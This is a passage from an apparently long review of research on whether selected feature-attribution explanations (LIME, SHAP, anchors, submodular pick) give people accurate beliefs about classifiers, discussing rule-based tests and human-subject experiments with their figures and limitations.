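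The rewriting caused much of the problem. In one case the language model replaced "about" with "not" in "the dumbest, sketchiest movie on record about an aspiring writer's coming-of-age", which leaves the insult intact. The figure rose to 56.2% for sentences of six words or fewer, where there is less to negate by mistake. Testing a belief on predictions removes the dependence on weights, but the altered texts have to differ in the intended way.

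### Later attempts to test beliefs

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, adopted ExSum's form of rule and its definition of validity, but objected to the sharp boundary between weights that satisfy a rule and weights that don't. Suppose a belief requires weights of at least 0.3, and 80% of the relevant weights meet that threshold. Validity is 80% whether the remaining weights are all 0.29 or all −0.9, although the belief is nearly right in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

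They therefore added two measures. The first is the median distance from an explanation that satisfies the belief to the other explanations. The second tests whether those distances separate the cases that satisfy the belief from those that do not. Both depend on how the researcher defines distance. In a test on artificial data, leaving out a feature irrelevant to the belief cut the median distance from 0.20 to 0.09.

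The method also handles beliefs about parts of an input larger than a word. Cinà and colleagues planted a bias in one question-answering model by training it on passages whose answer was always in the first sentence, and trained another model on passages with answers spread throughout. The scores revealed the bias, as the first sentence consistently received about half of the total weight in the biased model's explanations, while its share varied much more in the other model's.

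A less convincing case involved a network that judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in an image. The correct answer depends on the sizes of the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest shape. Those three together usually received less than half the weight, and Cinà and colleagues concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations. But a network has to look at the other shapes to work out which are the largest and smallest, so we should expect it to give them some weight. The score confirmed where the weight was, but it didn't show that the network relied on spurious correlations.

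Other researchers have tried to write the rules automatically. *CFIRE* (2025) looks for sets of features that are often important together in local explanations of tabular data. For each set, it finds the smallest box of feature values that contains the relevant examples, and its rules apply only inside those boxes. *DISCO* (2024) argues that rules aggregated from local explanations are unsuitable for text because they rely on single terms and do not capture causes.

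Results from Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, support the complaint about single terms. They trained language models for classification tasks such as detecting spam, sarcasm and toxic comments, then built short rules to reproduce the classifiers' decisions on unseen texts. Some rules used the words in the text. Others used words read out of the classifier's internal state, so a negative review could activate "worse" without containing it.

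On average across five tasks, rules with 32 literal words matched the classifier's decisions 74.6% of the time. Rules with a single internal variable matched 80.4%, and rules with 16 matched 91.6%. If a classifier's decisions depend mainly on what it infers from a whole passage, beliefs about individual words may predict them poorly no matter how well someone chooses the explanations.

A rule can match many of a classifier's decisions just by solving the task, so Gao and colleagues looked at 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong. Rules based on internal variables reproduced 66.2% of those decisions, compared with 50.9% for rules based on literal words. The rules based on internal variables still reproduced 63.7% after the researchers refitted them to the true labels instead of the classifiers' decisions. The choice of variables therefore seems to matter more than how the rule combines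 them.

These rules are short enough to read, but the words in them can mislead. In one negative review, the internal variable "amazing" was active alongside "worse". Gao and colleagues caution that these names label events inside the classifier and do not have their ordinary meanings. A reader who takes "amazing" as praise could form a false belief from a rule that predicts the classifier well.

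## Experiments in which people saw explanations picked for coverage

Experiments with people avoid the need to guess what a reader would conclude, but few of them test how to select the explanations. Only two papers appear to have compared submodular pick with random pick on human readers, and neither made that comparison for a neural network. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues report two such experiments, in which crowd workers judged and repaired a text classifier. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used selected explanations to teach people to recognise fake hotel reviews. (Ribeiro and colleagues' other user studies, on huskies and wolves and on anchors, do not report picking explanations for coverage.)

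### Choosing the better of two classifiers

The first LIME experiment used the two newsgroup classifiers, both support vector machines, one of which was trained on posts without much of the misleading vocabulary. To find out which was better, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The original classifier was more accurate than the other on held-out posts (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on the web pages (57.3% versus 69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse one.

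The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side, each explanation containing at most six words. The worker then said which classifier would do better in the real world.

There were four groups of 100 workers. Two groups saw random posts, and two saw posts from a version of submodular pick that alternated between the two classifiers' explanations. Within each pair, one group saw LIME explanations and the other saw explanations from a simpler method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, his doctoral thesis, gives the share of workers who chose correctly:

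| Explanation method | Random pick | Submodular pick |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 75% | 89% |
| Word removal | 68% | 80% |

Guessing would have produced the correct choice 50% of the time. If all the workers who noticed a real difference chose correctly and the rest guessed, then half noticed a difference with randomly picked LIME explanations, and 78% did with submodular pick.

With 100 workers per group, the 95% confidence interval for LIME's 14-point gap runs from about 3.5 to 24.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 12-point gap for word removal is borderline, since its interval starts at about zero. Selection seems to have mattered at least as much as the explanation method, since replacing word removal with LIME added only seven to nine points.

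These intervals account for differences between workers but not between sets of posts. Submodular pick returns the same posts whenever it gets the same explanations, so all 100 workers in a group probably judged the same six posts, which may have been unusually revealing.

Random pick could do worse because it can miss a suspicious word. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, so about 23% of random sets of six would not contain it. Those sets could still include other suspicious words, but their readers would have less evidence. Submodular pick is likely to include a word that common early on, provided LIME gives it weight.

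The experiment had no group that saw the posts without explanations. But Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice the problem, so the explanations probably did help.

Madsen and colleagues cite this experiment as the human validation of submodular pick. The experiment is good evidence that coverage-based selection helps people reject a bad model when its flaws are easy to recognise. A worker could succeed just by noticing that one list of words had little to do with religion.

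### Deleting misleading words

In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Each worker read ten explanations, each with ten words, and marked the words the classifier should stop using. Ribeiro and colleagues then removed those words, retrained the classifier, and gave it to new workers.

In the first round, ten workers produced ten classifiers. Five new workers examined each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. Each worker took 3.6 minutes on average, so getting from the original classifier to a final one took just under 11 minutes of human work. The workers did not know about the web pages that the researchers used for testing.

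Accuracy on the web pages rose above the original 57.3% with both selection methods, and rose more with submodular pick. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the gains as curves without giving numbers. For each final classifier, workers had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random pick.

Part of that difference may come from how many different words the workers saw. Ten explanations of ten words each can show at most 100 different words, or 300 over three rounds. Submodular pick avoids repetition, so it shows more different words than random pick does. Workers with submodular pick removed two-thirds of the 300-word maximum, and those with random pick removed about half.

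Seeing more words can help someone clean up a classifier without giving them a better understanding of the model. Neither experiment tested a plain list of the classifier's most important words, which would avoid repetition altogether. Such a list might do well, since in Arora and colleagues' study global word weights helped people edit reviews against BERT, while local explanations did not.

Some errors in the explanations would also have had little effect on this task. If LIME wrongly gave weight to an irrelevant word, deleting the word would do little harm. The 250 final classifiers all descended from the work of ten first-round workers, so they are not 250 independent results.

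Most workers agreed on what to delete. Of the 200 words removed with submodular pick, 174 were selected by at least half the workers and 68 by all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. The agreement also suggests that the bad words were easy to spot, as post headers and the names of frequent posters would be.

### Learning to recognise fake hotel reviews

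Lai and colleagues used a task where common sense helps less, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their data consisted of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and half written by crowd workers who had imagined a stay. A linear support vector machine classified 86.3% of held-out reviews correctly, and BERT classified 90.9%. People find the task hard because the useful clues are not obvious. The word "Chicago", for example, is a sign of a fake review, since people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

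In the example-based tutorials, participants worked through ten training reviews. For each one, they guessed whether it was genuine, then saw the true answer, the linear classifier's prediction, and the ten most important words, in green for genuine and red for fake. They then judged 20 new reviews without help.

One group saw ten random reviews and another saw ten chosen by submodular pick. A third saw reviews chosen by a variant that Lai and colleagues based on spaced repetition, which means returning to material after a gap to remember it better. In this variant, a word counts only if it appears in two chosen reviews at least three places apart, such as the first and the fourth. The 63% guarantee no longer applies, because a word's first appearance adds nothing and a later one can add its full importance.

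Two more groups received written guidelines based on earlier research, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives. One of these groups also saw the spaced examples. A control group had no training. Each of the six groups had 80 people, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Lai and colleagues preregistered their predictions that selected examples would beat random ones and that spaced repetition would beat submodular pick.

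Neither prediction came true. People scored about 60% after each kind of tutorial, higher than the control group, but no two kinds of tutorial differed significantly. Random examples (p = 0.007) and guidelines (p = 0.018) did significantly better than no training, but examples from submodular pick did not. The difference between random and submodular pick was not significant, so these results don't show that random pick is better.

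The experiment could have missed a small advantage. With two groups of 80 people judging 20 reviews each, it could reliably detect only a gap of about five percentage points or more, even if chance were the only source of variation. People also differ in ability, which makes the smallest detectable gap larger.

Still, the conditions favoured coverage-based selection. Lai and colleagues used a linear classifier, which gives a word the same weight in every review, and their explanations were exact because they took the weights directly from the classifier instead of estimating them with LIME. A participant who saw "Chicago" in red once had therefore learned its direction for all reviews, and the sign changes that mislead readers of the five-review example could not occur. Seeing a word again could only help people remember it, because the direction they had first seen was already correct.

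Memory and comprehension seem to have been the main obstacles. Before the large experiment, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students go through tutorials while thinking aloud. Twelve of them saw examples selected by submodular pick or spaced repetition, and all twelve were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake. They made up reasons to help them remember the words.

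Seven of the twelve participants mostly memorised words or matched patterns, and one recited that "Chicago is deceptive". Another decided that nobody would take the time to write a genuine review of more than five lines, although the classifier's features were single words, not length.

A second experiment with 480 people supports this account. Everyone first went through the guidelines and the ten spaced examples. Those who then judged new reviews without help again scored about 60%, while those who saw the important words of each new review in red and green scored about 70%. Highlighting the words in a single colour, without showing their direction, brought no significant gain. People apparently could not recall the direction of the words, even right after the tutorial.

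### Skill at the task and knowledge of the model

Lai and colleagues scored people's answers against the true labels rather than the classifier's output, so their results measure skill at recognising fake reviews. A person who had learned exactly how the classifier behaves and always gave its answer would have scored 86.3% on average.

A score of 60% is a poor measure of how well someone knows the classifier. If a person is right on 60% of reviews and the classifier is right on 86.3%, they may agree on as few as 46% of the reviews or as many as 74%, depending on how their mistakes overlap.

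An improvement over the control group could come from something other than the explanations, because the tutorials also gave people ten rounds of practice with the true answers, and the control group had none. The classifier also happened to be right about all ten reviews in each tutorial, so participants had no way to learn where it went wrong.

### What happened with a neural network

Lai and colleagues included BERT in a third experiment, also with 480 people in six groups. They compared three sources of highlighted words: the linear classifier's weights, LIME weights for BERT, and BERT's attention, internal numbers for how strongly the network draws on each word. For each source, one group did a tutorial first and one did not. All groups saw highlights in the reviews they judged.

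The tutorials used spaced repetition rather than submodular pick, so the experiment did not test ordinary feature coverage on BERT. It also had no group that saw random examples. Tutorials helped overall, but the source of the highlights made a larger difference. People did best with highlights from the linear classifier, worse with LIME's highlights for BERT, and worst with highlights from attention, although BERT was the more accurate model.

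Several things could explain the difference. LIME only estimates BERT's behaviour, whereas the linear classifier's weights are exact. Attention weights have no sign, so highlights based on them could not show whether a word pointed to a genuine or a fake review. BERT may also depend on phrases and context that single words cannot convey. The experiment cannot separate these reasons. It also cannot show how much of the difference came from the tutorials, because the highlights stayed in view during the test.

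In earlier work, Lai and colleagues found that the important words are less consistent for deep networks than for linear models. If different words matter in each review, ten reviews will cover a smaller share of the total importance, and a reader will see fewer of the words that matter in the next review. Good coverage would then be harder to achieve with BERT than with the linear classifier, even if every explanation were correct.

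### Tests of what people believed about a model

Other experiments with people compared submodular pick with a rival method instead of random pick, so they cannot show whether selecting explanations for coverage is better than selecting them at random. But some come closer to measuring what people believe about a model.

*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) describes a test with 30 data scientists who were not experts in lending. They saw four explanations of a random forest that estimated whether loan applicants would repay. For each of ten new applicants, they had to guess the model's estimate and say which of the four explained groups the applicant most resembled. Ten participants saw explanations from submodular pick, ten from MAME, a method that gradually merges the explanations of similar cases into larger groups, and ten from a simpler form of clustering.

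With MAME, people identified the right group for seven applicants out of ten. With each of the other two methods they averaged fewer than three, and random guessing among the four groups would give 2.5. So people who saw explanations from submodular pick could barely tell which one applied to a new case, even though all four stayed on the screen. Their guesses of the forest's estimates were also less accurate than those made with MAME.

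The groups were small, and the test suited MAME, which is designed to form groups, whereas submodular pick is designed to show important features. The right answer also depended on the new applicant's attribution weights, which participants did not see. However, neither method was consistently ahead in an automated test with random forests on the same loan data, where a program matched each applicant to an explanation. This suggests that the explanations from submodular pick contained usable information, but that people could not work out when to apply each one. People reading ExplainReduce's explanations face the same problem.

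*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tested people's beliefs about which subjects an AI system is good at. Crowd workers either answered questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let the AI answer for them, without seeing its answer first. The researchers simulated the AI so that they would know its actual strengths. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

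One group of 50 workers learned from 18 examples chosen by LIME's selection method. They answered the first nine themselves and wrote down a lesson from each, then looked at the other nine. The examples included every topic, but only 14 of the 50 workers drew the right lessons.

In a second group, 25 of 50 workers drew the right lessons from nine examples selected by the researchers' own method, although those examples left out two of the topics. The difference from the first group is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). But the second group also saw two contrasting examples for each lesson and a list of the most important words in similar questions, which may have helped more than the selection did. Of the other 25 workers, 11 wrote irrelevant lessons and 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, for instance that the AI was good at questions about people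 when it was good only at questions about musicians. The researchers compared their method with random selection only on simulated learners.

Workers who had written accurate lessons still often let the AI answer questions on topics where it was wrong. Scoring only final decisions can therefore underestimate what people have learned, and scoring only their stated beliefs can overestimate how much they will use it.

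In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) also compared submodular pick with their own method, GAM, which groups similar explanations and reports how many inputs each group contains. They showed 55 credit-modelling practitioners an explanation from each method and asked which would more intuitively help them improve the model. The answers split almost equally between GAM, submodular pick and no preference. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether either explanation gave the practitioners accurate beliefs.

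## Experiments on how people generalise from a few explanations

Even with a well-chosen set of explanations, readers have to generalise to inputs the set leaves out. Several experiments show what people tend to conclude from a few explanations and how often they are right. None of them reports choosing the explanations for feature coverage, so they can't show whether that kind of selection works.

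### A pattern that holds everywhere

Readers did well at spotting the planted fault in the wolf and husky classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a neural network, using twenty photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

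Researchers showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

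Before seeing the explanations, ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background, though all 12 also offered other guesses. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow, including at least 13 of the 15 who had mentioned neither snow nor the background before.

Some participants might have noticed the snow without the explanations. No group looked at the photographs twice without them, and the classifier's two mistakes were strong clues. But a second look alone probably would not have doubled the number who mentioned snow. The experiment also had no reliable classifier for comparison, so the loss of trust could partly reflect a general suspicion of any model whose workings people can see.

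The students had an easy generalisation to make because snow determined almost every prediction, always in the same direction. They could have learned the rule for all the other photographs from the explanation of a single wolf photograph.

### Predicting outputs from weights

Hase and Bansal set a harder task with two neural networks, the film-review classifier and one that used census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses. They tried five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, a similar known example (a prototype), a series of small edits that would flip the prediction, and a combination of all four.

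In half of the experiment, participants studied examples with explanations, then predicted the network's output on new inputs shown without explanations. In the other half, they saw an input with its explanation and predicted the network's output on an altered version of that input. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after the explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns pool both kinds of test, and the last two pool both kinds of data.

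| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that flip the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and prototypes on altered inputs (p = 0.032) produced statistically significant changes among these twenty, and chance alone would produce about one. But most of the 95% confidence intervals extend about nine or ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. It had only about four tests for each combination of explanation and data.

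Only the column for new inputs bears on generalisation, and none of its results are statistically significant. Participants did better on altered inputs with every kind of explanation except LIME. On that task, the explanation stayed in view and the altered input closely resembled the explained one, so participants had less to remember and extrapolate.

The difference between LIME's results on reviews and on census records may come from the number of features. Every census record has an age and a marital status, so a weight on either is relevant to the next record. With five weighted words in each of sixteen film reviews, a person sees weights for at most 80 different words, and few of those will appear in the next review.

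Choosing reviews for feature coverage might narrow that gap. Hase and Bansal considered such methods but decided against them, because two of their explanation types have no comparable notion of coverage and because they doubted the methods would help with text. They acknowledge that LIME and anchors might have done better with coverage-based selection.

Forgetting does not fully explain the poor results either. Arora and colleagues gave people one test review after every two training reviews, so they could use what they had learned straight away. During training, participants could also edit a review and watch the classifier's output and the highlighted words change. Even so, people who had seen the linear classifier's weights were no better at guessing its output on new reviews.

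Most of the benefit in the editing task disappeared when the weights were hidden. During training, people who saw the linear classifier's weights changed its prediction in 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for people who saw no weights. In the test, with the weights hidden from everyone, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. The advantage in lowering the classifier's confidence shrank from 13.3 points to 3.0. Because the classifier was linear, anything people learned about a word in one review was still true in the next.

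### Knowing where an explanation stops applying

Unlike anchors, LIME's weights don't specify the conditions under which they apply. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues call this "unclear coverage" and argue that it leads people to apply explanations where they don't hold. One of their anchors, for a system that answered questions about a picture, was the single word "What". The system answered "dog" to many questions containing that word, including "What floor is featured in this picture?"

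The experiment involved 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They worked with two datasets, one about income and the other about rearrest. For each dataset, they first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and later a second. After each stage, they tried to predict the model's output on ten new records. They also predicted a system's answers to questions about two images, with at most one explanation per image. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and one image, and anchors for the other dataset and image.

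Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table shows how often they answered, and how often those answers were right, with and without an explanation.

| Task | Answered, none | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchor | Right, none | Right, LIME | Right, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
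| Rearrest | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| First image | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% |
| Second image | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% |

The first image shows overgeneralisation most clearly. After seeing a single LIME explanation, people felt able to answer 71.5% of the questions, up from 39.8%, but their answers were slightly less reliable. With an anchor, people answered fewer questions and were nearly always right.

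Including the questions people declined to answer changes the comparison. Multiplying the two figures shows that, on the first image, people answered about 41% of all questions correctly and 30% incorrectly with LIME, 30% and 2% with an anchor, and 24% and 15% with no explanation. LIME therefore led to the most correct predictions but also the most mistakes made with confidence. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy would probably prefer the anchor, because they would be safer leaving a question open than being sure of a wrong answer.

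A second explanation did not reliably help. Among people shown LIME explanations, precision rose from 68.3% to 89.9% on the income data but fell from 98.1% to 72.9% on the rearrest data. People shown anchors answered many more questions after a second anchor, but their precision fell from 100% to 87.4% on income and from 97.8% to 95.8% on rearrest. Only about 13 people saw each kind of explanation for each task, so changes this large may partly reflect which records the explanations covered.

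Anchors did far better here than in Hase and Bansal's experiment, probably in large part because the tests had different rules. Hase and Bansal required an answer for every input because they didn't want to favour explanations that apply to only a few cases.

Suppose the students in the *Anchors* study had also been required to answer every question, and had tossed a coin whenever they would have said "I don't know". On the income data, they would have been right about 72% of the time with one anchor, 66% with one LIME explanation and 54% with none. On the rearrest data, the figures would have been 62%, 77% and 71%. Anchors would then have produced the highest accuracy on one dataset and the lowest on the other. Real guesses might be more accurate than coin tosses, but the calculation shows that people lose the main benefit of a clear rule when they can't decline to answer.

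### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

Readers can also misjudge what an explanation shows. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied this mistake separately from errors in the explanations by using only decision trees and logistic regressions, which are simple enough for them to guarantee that every explanation was accurate.

The 200 participants were crowd workers in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, in random order:

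- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change if two measurements varied
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would flip one person's prediction
- the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, after seeing the map for glucose and BMI, participants also judged the statement that these were the most influential of the seven measurements. The map does not show this, and Xuan and colleagues had picked the two measurements at random from those the model used.

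| Explanation | Right about the settled statement | Right about the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%, so with three of the four explanations, people were worse than chance at recognising that the explanation left a question open. People understood the map and the bar chart best, but were also most likely to miss the limits of these two explanations.

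The test may have encouraged some of these mistakes. People generally expect a survey question to have an answer, so they may have avoided "cannot infer". That would lower all four scores in the last column but wouldn't obviously explain why the bar chart did so much worse than the smallest change. But the statements were different for each explanation, so some may have been more tempting than others.

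People who read LIME explanations can make the same mistake as people who read the map. Both see a few features and may assume that those features matter most to the whole model. The assumption is more tempting with LIME because the words it shows have the largest estimated effects on one prediction, but those words may not matter most for other inputs.

The experiment in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) comes closer to the case of a person with a single explanation of a neural network. John-Mathews asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. One group of 100 got no explanation. A second saw the SHAP weights for a small neural network's decision, and a third learned how much the loan's amount or duration would have to change for the same network to accept it. The fourth saw a complete points system,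 based on a logistic regression, which added up points for each feature and compared the total with a threshold.

Participants rated how well they could predict the algorithm's decision on another application. They then answered two questions about which features had counted for or against them, and two about what would happen if a feature changed, for instance if the bank had approved more of their past applications.

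| | No explanation | SHAP weights | Smallest change | Points system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated ability to predict other cases (1 to 7) | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 5.02 |
| Right answers about other cases (out of 2) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| Right answers about their own case (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

People who saw SHAP weights were the best at saying how their own features had affected the model's output, so they had understood the explanation. They also felt more able than the first group to predict other cases (p = 0.04). But they answered questions about other cases no better than people who had seen no explanation.

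The SHAP weights may not have contained the answers. One question was what would happen if the applicant had life insurance instead of a car, which a weight for owning a car doesn't settle. The sensible reply was "I don't know", which counted as wrong, so the score of 0.80 is not evidence of bad reasoning. People's mistake was in their rating, because they felt they had learned more about other cases from the explanation than they had.

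Participants who learned the smallest change did worse than those with no explanation (p = 0.02). Their explanation mentioned only the amount and duration of the loan, while the questions about other cases concerned property and past approvals. John-Mathews suggests that the explanation drew attention away from everything it didn't mention, and warns that a company could use such explanations to mislead.

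### Confidence before and after a test

People overestimate how well they understand things like bicycles and tides, and lower their estimates once they have to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same effect in people who used SHAP explanations to work out how a whole model behaves.

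The model was a random forest that used seven features to predict whether a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications, with colours showing how far each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could call up 16 more at any time, or invent an applicant and see the prediction. This gave them much more information than a fixed set of six or ten explanations would have. Forty people recruited through a university took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers took part alone.

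The crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 after studying the predictions without explanations. The rating rose to 4.75 after they explored the explanations, and hardly changed when they wrote down how the model worked or took a prediction test. It fell only when they saw their results, to 3.64, lower than before they saw any explanation.

In the moderated group, the rating fell sooner, from 4.60 to 3.95 when participants had to write down how the model worked, and ended at 3.73. These participants had spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 for the crowd workers, and spent longer writing. Putting a belief into words may therefore expose gaps in it, but only if people make the effort.

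The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five bands a predicted risk would fall into, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give 1.86 right answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, or about a third of the questions. Both groups' answers were also closer to correct than guesses would have been, so they had some idea of which applicants had a high predicted risk. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the explanations and how much from common sense about debt.

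The fall in the ratings probably overstates the illusion. Almost anyone would lower their rating after getting five of eight questions wrong, even if the first rating was reasonable. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others, and a person can know that and still pick the wrong risk band. John-Mathews's result is less open to this objection, because it compares people's rating of their ability to predict other cases with a test of that ability.

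Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which showed how they moved from single cases to general beliefs. They scanned the colours for anything unusual, compared pairs of applicants, and formed rules. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then found an exception after calling up more applications. Some remembered fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Others expected a feature to work in only one direction and called the model illogical when it didn't. Several of these errors involve features whose effects depend on other features, just as the effect of "not" in a film review depends on the other words.

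Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, but only for statements that the explanation left open. When an explanation settled whether a statement was true, people who judged it correctly were more confident than people who didn't. When it left the statement open, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. This reversal was statistically significant for the bar chart and for the model itself. A reader's confidence may therefore help indicate whether they have understood what an explanation shows, but not whether their inferences beyond it are justified.

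Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, found a similar gap between actual and reported understanding among 50 crowd workers who read explanations of a model for heart disease. As the explanations became more complex, people made more mistakes about which features the model used but didn't report understanding it significantly less. However, longer explanations mention more features, which leaves more room for mistakes.

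People seem better at comparing two kinds of explanation than at judging how much they know. In the *Anchors* study, 24 of the 26 students said they would be more precise with anchors than with LIME, which matches the overall results. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

### Why the results differ

The experimental results conflict most over explanations of a whole model. Arora and colleagues found that global word weights helped people edit reviews to mislead BERT, but local explanations did not. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found nearly the opposite for images. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a neural network would label each of 40 images a zebra.

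The explanations scored concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" instead of single pixels. One group saw no explanation and was right 69% of the time. A second saw the average importance of each concept for the zebra class and was right 65% of the time. A third saw those averages together with the scores for the image in question and was right 82% of the time.

The third group had an explanation for every image it was tested on, so it did not have to generalise from a few. The 82% is therefore comparable to the training phase of Arora and colleagues' experiment, when people could see the weights and also did much better than the control group. Similarly, Lai and colleagues found that people recognised more fake reviews with the important words highlighted than from memory. In all three experiments, explanations helped most with the inputs they explained.

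People could use some of the global explanations more directly than others. An editor can see from a list of word weights which words to remove from any review, but a machine-learning researcher learns little about zebras from the average importance of stripes. The researcher also can't tell from that average whether the network will accept a cross between a zebra and a donkey, which was one of the test images. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images were unusual cases and that the task may not have suited global explanations.

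Even with an explanation in view, people gained little on the images that the network got wrong. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 84% on images the network got right, but only from 68% to 74% on those it got wrong, which is not a significant change. The network made only 11 wrong predictions, so the result for those images is uncertain. It is still a reason for caution, because people most need to foresee the network's mistakes. Some participants wondered whether the list of concepts left out something that the network relied on.

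Many of the other differences come from the task, since spotting the snow took only one feature and predicting an output meant combining several. The kind of model matters less than one might expect. People failed to predict the outputs of Arora and colleagues' linear classifier and misread accurate explanations of Xuan and colleagues' decision trees, while LIME's best result in Hase and Bansal's experiment was for a neural network. People overgeneralise from simple models too, although complicated models make generalising harder because a weight seen in one explanation may not hold for other inputs.

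The evidence that format matters is better, because the *Anchors* study varied the format while keeping the models and tasks the same. But anchors differ from LIME's weights in several ways at once. They state their conditions, require no arithmetic, and are quicker to apply. On the first image, students took 5.4 seconds per prediction with an anchor and 8.6 with LIME. Format also mattered in Hong and Roth's experiment with a language model as the reader, where whole sentences helped far more than single words.

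An experimenter could measure how much the stated conditions contribute by giving two groups the same LIME weights and telling only one group which inputs the weights apply to. A general warning would probably not be enough, because most people misjudged what Xuan and colleagues' map implied about the two measurements it showed, even with a note that all the others stayed fixed.

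## Failures documented in neural networks

Studies of neural networks have found that a few explanations can mislead because of how a method defines features, how it estimates their weights, or which dataset it searches for examples. In other studies, people overlooked faults because they didn't know what to look for. Most of these studies did not use submodular pick, but submodular pick relies on the same steps.

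### Features that don't match across inputs

Submodular pick adds up a feature's weights over all inputs, so it must match features across inputs. This seems easy for film reviews, because a word such as "boring" has the same spelling in each one. For photographs, LIME divides each picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and greys out patches where it would delete words from a text. Two photographs almost never contain an identical patch. If each patch counts as a separate feature, no two explanations share a feature, and the algorithm merely ranks photographs by the sum of the square roots of their weights, so it could pick six nearly identical pictures of the same wolf.

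Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the importance score for images would have to measure something comparable across pictures, such as colour, and they left the selection of images to future work.

*Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a version of submodular pick for images that alters whole patches instead of single pixels. But ordinary LIME already alters patches within one image, and doing so doesn't determine which patches in different images count as the same feature.

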